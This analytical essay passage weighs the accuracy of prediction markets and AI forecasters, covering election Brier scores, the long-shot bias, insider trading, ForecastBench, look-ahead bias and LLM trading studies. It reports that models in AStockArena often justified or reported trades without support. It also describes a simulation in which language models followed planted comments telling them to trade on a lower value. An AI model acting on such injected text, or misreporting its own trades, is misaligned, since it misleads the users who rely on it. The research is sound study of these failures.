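Elections provide the least evidence, although they attract the most attention. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) scored forecasts for each day of the month before the 2024 presidential election. Four markets, including Kalshi, had average Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while the three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252 (lower is better). A trader who used any of those models to bet against Kalshi's prices would have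 lost money.

A small difference in forecasts produced the wide gap in scores. A forecaster who gave Donald Trump a 59 per cent chance every day would have scored about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for one who always said 50 per cent. Trump won, and the markets had leaned towards him while the models had not. The battleground states add little evidence, because polling errors tend to go in the same direction in all of them.

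In November 2026 the advantage went to forecasters who leaned towards the Democrats. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) gave the markets credit for the overall result of the midterm elections, but two models had been more confident of it. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists the final odds of a Democratic majority in the House:

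| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic House, per cent |
|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (Morris's model) | 98 |
| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver's model) | 96 |
| Polymarket | 94.5 |
| Kalshi | 94 |
| The Economist and Split Ticket | 92–93 |
| VoteHub | 89 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84 |

This ranking is weak evidence of skill. If the true chance was 94 per cent, a model that forecast 98 would still rank above Kalshi 94 times in 100.

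Individual races provide more outcomes to score, and Polymarket's results on them were mixed. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared Polymarket with the company's own panel of people with strong forecasting records. The panel did better on the day before the election, with an average Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races against Polymarket's 0.101. These scores assume that the Democrat won Alaska, where the race was undecided, and a Republican win there would have widened the gap. But Mark's Math's *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (2026) found that Polymarket scored better than Silver's model in the House races.

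Good Judgment and Morris both graded their own forecasts, and a single national swing affected most of the races. The panel was more confident than Polymarket about Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won. The two elections suggest that markets are about as accurate as the best models and have no lasting lead over them.

Prediction markets are easier to beat when few people trade on them. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the 2024 election and attracted a total of less than $250,000. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.241, hardly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 per cent every time. The polling model FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. Crane and Strumpf calculated that a trader who followed the model would have made money.

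### Overpriced long shots

The best-documented error in prediction market prices is that cheap contracts are overpriced. Bürgi and colleagues examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the final ten days of trading. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost on average over 60 per cent of their money after fees. Contracts above 50 cents earned small positive returns.

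A small error in probability is enough to produce such losses. Suppose a $1 contract costs 5 cents and pays out 3 per cent of the time. The buyer loses 2 cents on average, or 40 per cent of the price. The person on the other side pays 95 cents for a contract that pays out 97 per cent of the time, and gains the same 2 cents on average, or 2.1 per cent.

Buying expensive contracts on Kalshi is still slightly profitable after the fee. Bürgi and colleagues found that returns after fees were reliably positive for contracts above 70 cents. At 95 cents, the fee is about a third of a cent, which cuts the return to 1.75 per cent. One loss at that price cancels the winnings from about 20 successful bets. By the square-root rule for telling skill from luck, a trader would need roughly 420 independent bets at 95 cents to expect a t-statistic of 2.

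There is also little money to win on most contracts. Traders staked a median of 8,982 dollars per contract, counting both sides. If all of it had changed hands at 95 cents, someone who bought the entire favoured side would have expected to make about 150 dollars. Small markets can't fully explain the bias, though, because it was nearly as strong in the busiest fifth of contracts. But the bias seemed to weaken in early 2025, as trading grew.

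The bias also appears when two markets price the same thing. Pat Akey and colleagues compared Polymarket's contracts on Bitcoin and Ethereum prices with probabilities implied by options. According to the abstract in Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026), the two broadly agreed, but the gaps were largest for extreme events and in volatile periods. Ordinary risk premiums should affect both markets alike, so they can't easily explain these gaps.

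### Who earns the profits

On Kalshi, every trade has a "maker", who posts an offer and waits, and a "taker", who accepts it. Bürgi and colleagues found that takers lost 31 per cent on the average contract and makers lost 10 per cent. These losses look large because cheap contracts have the same weight in the averages as expensive ones. Before fees, the money that one side loses goes to the other. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more gained 2.6 per cent on average, but they paid no fees in the years studied. Kalshi began charging makers fees after April 2025.

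Makers gain an advantage by waiting for a better price, but waiting also exposes them to traders who know more. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) measured this risk using 41.6 million Kalshi trades. In the markets where informed traders moved prices most, makers still earned twice as much per contract as elsewhere. They made up for their losses to informed traders by profiting from other people who bet too heavily on "yes" in markets that usually settled as "no".

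A small minority also takes most of the winnings on Polymarket. SportsGameOdds' *Prediction Markets Beat Professional Forecasters* reports that Akey and colleagues studied 2.4 million users and found that 68.8 per cent had lost money, while the top 1 per cent took 76.5 per cent of all gains. Luck and large stakes would produce some concentration even if nobody had skill. But a Yale study attributes the market's accuracy to about 3 per cent of traders and concludes that the majority pays for it, according to Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026).

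As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, informed traders' winnings pay for their research. In a prediction market, much of the money they win comes from people who bet for fun or out of loyalty.

### Do traders' politics bias the price?

During the 2024 campaign, critics argued that prediction markets overrated Trump's chances because their traders were mostly young men. Crane and Strumpf confirmed that 86 per cent of Kalshi's election traders were male and that half were under 30. But the money came from areas that had voted only 28 per cent Republican, so a market that reflected its traders' politics should have overrated Kamala Harris's chances.

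People who made a single trade seemed to bet on the candidate they liked, and put 73 per cent of their money on Harris. People who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93 per cent of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home area. This fits the older marginal-trader hypothesis that a few active, unbiased traders set the price.

Zitzewitz (2026), in *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?*, looked at returns from 1880 to 2025. According to Crane and Strumpf's summary, neither left-leaning nor right-leaning candidates were overpriced on average across many elections, so a trader couldn't have profited by always betting against one side. Errors could still have favoured the left in some years and the right in others.

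Party loyalty may matter more where experts can't bet much. *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Zitzewitz, 2026) examines PredictIt, a smaller exchange that limits each trader to 850 dollars per contract. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats put 36 per cent of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans put 58 per cent. In 2024 PredictIt's Brier score was 0.219, worse than the scores of the four markets without such a tight limit but better than those of the polling models.

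### Thin trading and overreaction

Most political contracts have very few traders. Free Systems' *Building the truth machine* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices typically exceeds 20 per cent of the midpoint. With a midpoint of 50 cents, a 20 per cent gap means buying at 55 cents and selling at 45. Someone who is certain that the true chance is 54 per cent can't expect to profit by accepting either offer, so the midpoint can stay 4 cents too low.

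However, Decker found no general tendency for larger markets to be more accurate than thinly traded ones. Such comparisons are hard to interpret, because people bet more on some subjects than others and those subjects may be harder to forecast. Decker therefore used the fact that Polymarket traders tend to bet part of their winnings on subjects they already follow. If weather enthusiasts happen to win money on an election, more money flows into weather markets for reasons unrelated to the weather. In the short run, this extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy. It might still help in the long run, since larger markets give experts more reason to build good models.

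Prices may also overreact to news. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, found that the price jump on Polymarket after the 2024 debate between Joe Biden and Trump largely reversed, while the change after the attempt to assassinate Trump lasted. Two events are too few to establish a pattern, because even unpredictable prices reverse about half the time. According to research quoted in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, traders often overreact to news and then correct.

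Some of these reversals may be impossible to profit from. If the true probability stays at 50 per cent and trades alternate between buyers paying 55 cents and sellers accepting 45, the recorded price falls after every rise. But a trader who tried to exploit this at the available prices would have to buy at 55 and sell at 45.

### Manipulation and inside information

Someone who wants a candidate to look popular can buy that candidate's contracts. The cost depends on how many people are ready to bet against the buyer. A manipulator who holds the price at 60 cents when the true chance is 50 per cent loses an average of 10 cents on every contract that others sell. The loss is 100,000 dollars if others sell a million contracts, but only 500 dollars if they sell 5,000.

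Manipulation also attracts traders who can profit by correcting the price. Diercks and colleagues cite work by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea showing that a market can still forecast reliably when someone is trying to manipulate it. This protection is weakest in markets with little trading and over short periods. Good Authority describes a scenario by the political scientist Andy Hall in which a candidate's price surges shortly before the 2028 election and CNN, a partner of Kalshi, covers the surge in detail. The price might return to normal within days, but voters or donors could already have reacted to the surge.

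A large bet isn't proof of manipulation. In 2024 one Polymarket trader bet 26 million dollars on Trump, according to DL News. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation had probably caused Trump's high price there, but he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known.

Trading on inside information brings prices closer to the truth, but other traders lose money and may stop making offers if they expect it to happen often. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that bets on the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado surged hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2025, and that Norwegian officials investigated. The law firm Katten notes that in April 2026 an American regulator charged a member of the armed forces with insider trading in contracts related to Nicolás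 Maduro.

A trader can also interfere with the outcome itself. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) mentions manipulated temperature readings among the year's scandals. A temperature contract pays out on an official reading from a particular station, so a person with access to that station's thermometer can change the payout.

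## Can AI out-forecast markets, and what happens when many traders use it?

In July 2026 several AI systems roughly matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on a public test called ForecastBench. In each round, entrants give probabilities for up to 500 questions about the future, and the organisers score them as the outcomes become known. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from Polymarket and three other forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

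The institute claimed only that the systems were likely as accurate as superforecasters. It found no statistically significant difference, with p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. A one-sided p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, so testing on more questions might reveal a difference.

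The human forecasts were also two years old. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the institute adjusts for question difficulty to compare them with AI systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams usually beat individuals, and rarely updated their forecasts. It adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But the institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

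The forecasting site Metaculus collects new human forecasts every season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, far too small to distinguish from luck. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a year-old judgment that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but has since been working with an AI forecasting company.

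The best human forecasters may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is irreducible. A large and lasting AI lead over fresh human forecasts would refute this prediction, but a tie would not test it.

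### Can AI beat the market price?

ForecastBench gives entrants a market price for each market question, so a system can score well by copying it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. A stricter test is whether a forecaster improves on the market. If $p$ is the forecast, $m$ is the market price and $o$ is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, the score for one question is

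$$(p-o)^2 - (m-o)^2$$

A negative average means the forecaster beat the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated this average for the 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions by 11 August. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests.

Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, with scores of −0.022 and −0.017 and p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. But 90 of the 527 forecasters could plausibly have had no true advantage or disadvantage, and luck alone would make about two of those 90 look this good. Dominus takes the ordinary p-values seriously because other people had singled out both entrants three weeks earlier. This argument is fair for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi AI, because the institute had singled out Cassi AI's system for already doing well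 on much the same data.

Forecasters saw a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, but the benchmark uses the price on the due date. Dominus is therefore not quite right to describe the benchmark as the price that forecasters saw. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so a forecaster could improve on the price they saw and still lose to the benchmark. On the published leaderboard, only 69 of 273 entries did better than someone who copied the older price, and that count makes no allowance for luck.

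The organisers also ran their own simpler models with and without the price. On an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so departing from it made the models' forecasts slightly worse. Even beating these prices wouldn't prove that anyone could make money, because some come from sites where people don't bet real money.

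A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from actively traded prediction markets. The system's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone.

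Combining an AI's forecast with the market's can improve on the market's alone, even if the AI is less accurate, when the two make different mistakes. Suppose the AI's typical error is 20 per cent larger than the market's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. A forecast that gives the AI 28 per cent of the weight and the market the rest then has an average squared error about 8 per cent smaller than the market's. A trader can therefore profit from an AI that is less accurate than the price overall, if it adds enough information that the price lacks to cover the cost of trading.

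### The Federal Reserve test

Good Judgment summarises a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market. This is not surprising, because the AI wrote in its explanation for the April 2026 meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Superforecasters seem to have done better than the market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier *Financial Times* article that found them 30 per cent more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. But the Federal Reserve normally meets only eight times a year, so the comparison covers few decisions. In one of Good Judgment's examples, from September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100 per cent chance, while market prices implied a little over 90. As with the odds on the 2026 House election,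 one correct call can't show that the more confident forecaster was more skilled.

### When the forecaster has already seen the answer

Researchers often test AI on past events to avoid waiting years for results. These tests can suffer from look-ahead bias, where a forecaster falsely appears skilled because it already had information about the outcome. For example, a language model's training text may include both a company's announcement and later articles about how its shares reacted.

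Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this by giving a model only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and asking whether the share price had risen or fallen that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The combined probability it gave to "up" and "down", $L$, measures how far it seemed to have memorised the outcome. On 29 July 2020, for example, Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318 per cent after news of a government loan. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99 per cent without being shown any news.

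They then asked the model to judge news headlines and compared its signal, $f$, with the next day's return:

$$r = a + b f + c L + d\,(f \times L)$$

If $d$ is positive, the headline signal works better on days when the model seemed to have already learned the outcome. Gao and colleagues found that a one-step improvement in the signal predicted a 0.21 percentage point higher return. This effect grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third, when $L$ was one standard deviation higher.

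Average values of $L$ fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training cutoff of December 2023, which is strong evidence that $L$ measures memory. The interaction $d$ was also no longer statistically significant in 2024, but this is less informative because it is hard to tell whether $L$ matters when it is nearly always close to zero.

Many economists try to avoid the problem by telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether this works for economic forecasts. One of their prompts gives figures for the American economy in spring 2005, forbids the use of any other knowledge from after May 2002, and asks for the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt keeps the figures and the 2002 limit but changes the stated current date to one well after the model's release. A model that obeys the limit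 should give the same spread of answers to both prompts.

None of the tested models passed. A model's answer could change even if its training data didn't include the outcome, because a sensible forecaster might trust information from 2002 less when it is 30 years old than when it is three. Still, the models' good record on past data is no longer a reliable guide to how well they will do in future.

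A second fake-date test looks for a different bias by moving the limit forward to the original forecast date. Even a model with no information about what happened next may have far more information about the politics and economic debates of 2005 than it will have about next year. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) mentions a study in which AI inflation forecasts were poor outside the period covered by the training data.

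A badly designed test can also leak future information to a forecaster that has no memory. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tests a simple rule that buys shares after good earnings news and sells them short after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade on 2026 data. But many of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so the rule was often trading on news that had not yet been published. When Wang let the rule trade only at the next opening price, it lost 0.07 per cent per trade.

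### Can language models pick shares?

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, tried to remove look-ahead bias by replacing names and dates with codes. Ten leading models traded shares from the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. To check that the codes hid enough, the researchers asked models to identify the shares and dates from the disguised data. The best model included the right share in its five guesses and came within seven trading days of the date only 1.5 per cent of the time.

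The ten models' returns ranged from a loss of 24.2 per cent to a gain of 85.3 per cent, and five beat the index, which gained 36.9 per cent. The researchers then estimated how much of each return came from the market as a whole, from styles such as buying volatile or recently rising shares, and from choosing individual shares well.

| Model | Total return, per cent | From the market | From style | From share selection |
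|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

The parts don't add up to the total return because they are averages over repeated runs, while the total comes from the median run. Nine of the ten models lost money by picking shares, and Claude Opus 4.7 roughly broke even. The four worst performers traded far more than the others. One of the study's conventional machine-learning models gained 86.6 per cent, slightly more than the best language model.

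The models received only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether they could profit from reading company accounts or news, where a language model might have an advantage. It also covers only one market over little more than two years.

In Wang's study, six small and medium-sized models traded shares in 56 large American companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026, and saw each news headline only after its publication time. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the market and to common investment styles accounted for 78 per cent of the return. The models bought the shares with the most favourable news, but in further tests, two of the models earned just as much without the headlines.

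Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a single good run is weak evidence of skill. The same noise makes the negative result less conclusive. By the square-root rule, a year of returns is enough to detect only very strong skill, so a model with weaker but still valuable skill could easily have failed the test.

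Stronger models have also struggled. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to each develop a strategy for Chinese shares using data from 2022 and 2023, then tested the strategies on 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but none of the nine beat a portfolio that held every share in equal amounts. This failure is more telling because models released in 2026 may have been trained on text about 2024, which would have given them an advantage.

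### Live trading

Live trading rules out look-ahead bias, but the public records are short or hard to check. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of an AI forecasting company said its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder of another company claimed to have beaten the stock market by 25 per cent. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Dan Schwarz, head of the forecasting company FutureSearch, says the company's profits on prediction markets fluctuate wildly because it has made only hundreds of trades.

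Schwarz also points out that trading profits don't have to come from better forecasts. He says most of the AI systems making money on Polymarket post offers to buy and sell, exploit price differences between contracts, or react to news faster than other traders. A system that turned $35 into $2 million may have been good at finding neglected contracts quickly but no better than a human expert at judging any one of them.

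Academic live tests are easier to check but have produced little sign of skill. In *NextFund* (2026), eight models traded shares in a few large companies, and in one set of results all eight lost money in the second quarter. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 models trading Chinese shares in real time. On 73 per cent of the occasions when a model traded, the study found at least one fault in how the model justified or reported the trade, most often a lack of supporting evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, concludes that research has not shown that any general AI method makes a lasting profit after costs.

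### Shared models and herding

These tests assume that one AI trades in a market of people. If many traders use similar models, their combined trades will move prices. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, including Andrew Lo, 2026) simulates this. The simulation divides each trader's order into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder, which might be a response to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion.

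If the remainders are unrelated, they cancel out in a large crowd. Suppose instead that each has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average over $N$ traders is then

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Only the first term shrinks as traders join. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and estimated $\sigma^2$ at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With eight traders, the variance would be about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if they were independent. With a million traders, the variance would still be 0.010.

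More capable models had more similar remainders, whether or not the same company made them. This is worrying because using models from different companies might then offer little protection. But seven models yield only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the reported p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

The simulated market contained language models, traders who bought and sold at random, and a dealer. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The design nearly guaranteed this result, because the models could see an estimate of the true value and the random traders ignored it.

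In another version, every model also read eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. When only language models traded, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. This shows that a shared source of bad information can cause large pricing errors in a market of similar traders. The result is weaker evidence of how often this would happen, because the comments were unanimous and told the models what to do, and the simulation had no well-informed trader who could profit by ignoring them.

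Traders with similar strategies have caused trouble before. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) gives the example of August 2007, when funds that used computer models to choose shares held similar positions and sold them at the same time. It also cites a survey in which 62 per cent of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions.

AI traders could also make prices less informative even if they don't all make the same mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulations by Winston Dou and colleagues in which informed traders learned by trial and error. They learned to react weakly to what they knew, without communicating with each other. Prices then reflected less of their information, and they all earned more than they would have by competing. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language models traded in a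 simple auction where human traders reliably reach efficient outcomes. The models did worse than humans, though the smallest model came closest to matching them.

### When everyone can read the public record

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, uses theory and simulation to ask what prices reveal when AI becomes good at analysing public data. In the model, every investor can see the same public record, and each also has a private clue, such as news of strong orders at a supplier. Better AI extracts more from the public record but doesn't provide any new clues. The number of shares an investor buys for each unit of good private news is

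$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma v}$$

where $\beta$ is how much the clue changes the forecast, $v$ is the variance that remains and $\gamma$ is dislike of risk.

Suppose a company's payoff is its underlying strength plus luck, and an investor's private clue is that strength plus an error. After the investor reads the public record, strength, luck and the error each have a variance of 1. Then $\beta$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 1.5, so the response is $0.33/\gamma$. If AI halves the variance of strength, $\beta$ falls to 0.33 and $v$ to 1.33, and the response falls to $0.25/\gamma$. The investor forecasts better but trades a quarter less on the private clue, so less of its information gets into the price.

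The same trades put more of the AI's analysis into the price, which helps people who can't do that analysis themselves. In one of Shimao's calculated examples, the spread of advanced AI raised what a simple forecaster could learn from the price by about 36 per cent, but lowered what the price added to an advanced forecaster's own analysis by about 13 per cent. Whether AI makes prices more informative therefore depends on how advanced the forecaster using them is.

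In simulated markets of neural networks, the benefit of upgrading from a weak model to a strong one also fell by 44 per cent as more investors upgraded. This decline follows from the theory under stated conditions, but the 44 per cent figure comes from only three training runs at each level of adoption.

Shimao also looked for the same pattern in real data. Adding current share-price information to forecasts of American companies' earnings reduced a simple model's squared error by 0.60 per cent and a richer model's by 0.14 per cent. This fits the idea that better forecasters have less to learn from prices, but it doesn't test whether AI trading has changed what prices reveal.

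### A theory in which the advantage lasts

*Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (Ellis, Piccione and Zhang, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about profits by assuming that traders' algorithms ignore some of the relations between variables. Each trader sees the price and some private signals. The trader's algorithm keeps only the strongest links that connect these variables and the asset's value without forming a loop. With three variables, it keeps two links and ignores the weakest.

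Suppose two groups of traders each have one signal, equal to the asset's value plus an independent error with the same variance as the value. Each signal then has a correlation of 0.71 with the value. If the price were the average of the two signals, it would have a correlation of 0.82 with the value and 0.87 with each signal. The link between a trader's own signal and the value is the weakest of the three, so every algorithm would drop it. Everyone would then trade on the price alone, so nobody's trades would put the signals into the price.

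So some traders must still use their own signals in equilibrium, which happens under this algorithm only if the price isn't too informative. In this example, the price can explain at most half the variance of the value, although the two signals together could explain two-thirds. Ellis and colleagues prove that such a limit remains even when random trading almost disappears. They conclude that traders always have a reason to pay for algorithms that process information, which would avoid Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox.

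This theorem covers one fairly simple algorithm. In the example, an algorithm that kept all three links would use both the price and the signal correctly, and the limit would disappear. A trader who used it while others used the simple one could profit from information missing from the price. The theorem does not show that this profit would survive if everyone used the better algorithm.

### Would a far better forecaster keep its profits?

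One view is that even a far better forecaster would profit only until prices reflected its trades. The founder said the Kalshi profits could not be repeated, because the system had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for the rest. The review of AI investing cites evidence that hedge funds marketed as using AI can lose their early lead as the technology spreads.

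A trading strategy that uses language models to read the news has weakened too. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes work by Antoine Didisheim and colleagues in which the strategy's five-year average Sharpe ratio fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after such models became widely available in 2018. They attribute the fall to other investors using similar tools. Versions using larger models earned more from 1996 to 2022, but those models may also have memorized more about those years, so it's unclear whether they earned more by reading the news better.

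The other view is that a firm that processes information better than its competitors earns a lasting return, even if no single pattern it finds lasts. Suppose the firm's new model finds patterns worth 10 million dollars in their first year, and competition halves their value every year after that. If the firm finds an equally valuable set each year, its income approaches 20 million dollars a year, but that income halves every year once it stops finding new ones.

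A lasting return therefore depends more on staying ahead of rivals than on how good the forecasts are. If every trader could rent the same excellent model, Shimao's results suggest that its extra value to each of them would shrink, and research would earn little more than its cost. If only one firm had the model, it could keep earning more, though its own trades would limit how much it could invest. The evidence so far suggests that returns do shrink for patterns that widely available models can find. But it can't rule out a lasting private lead, because a hedge fund that had one would keep it secret, as Schwarz points out.
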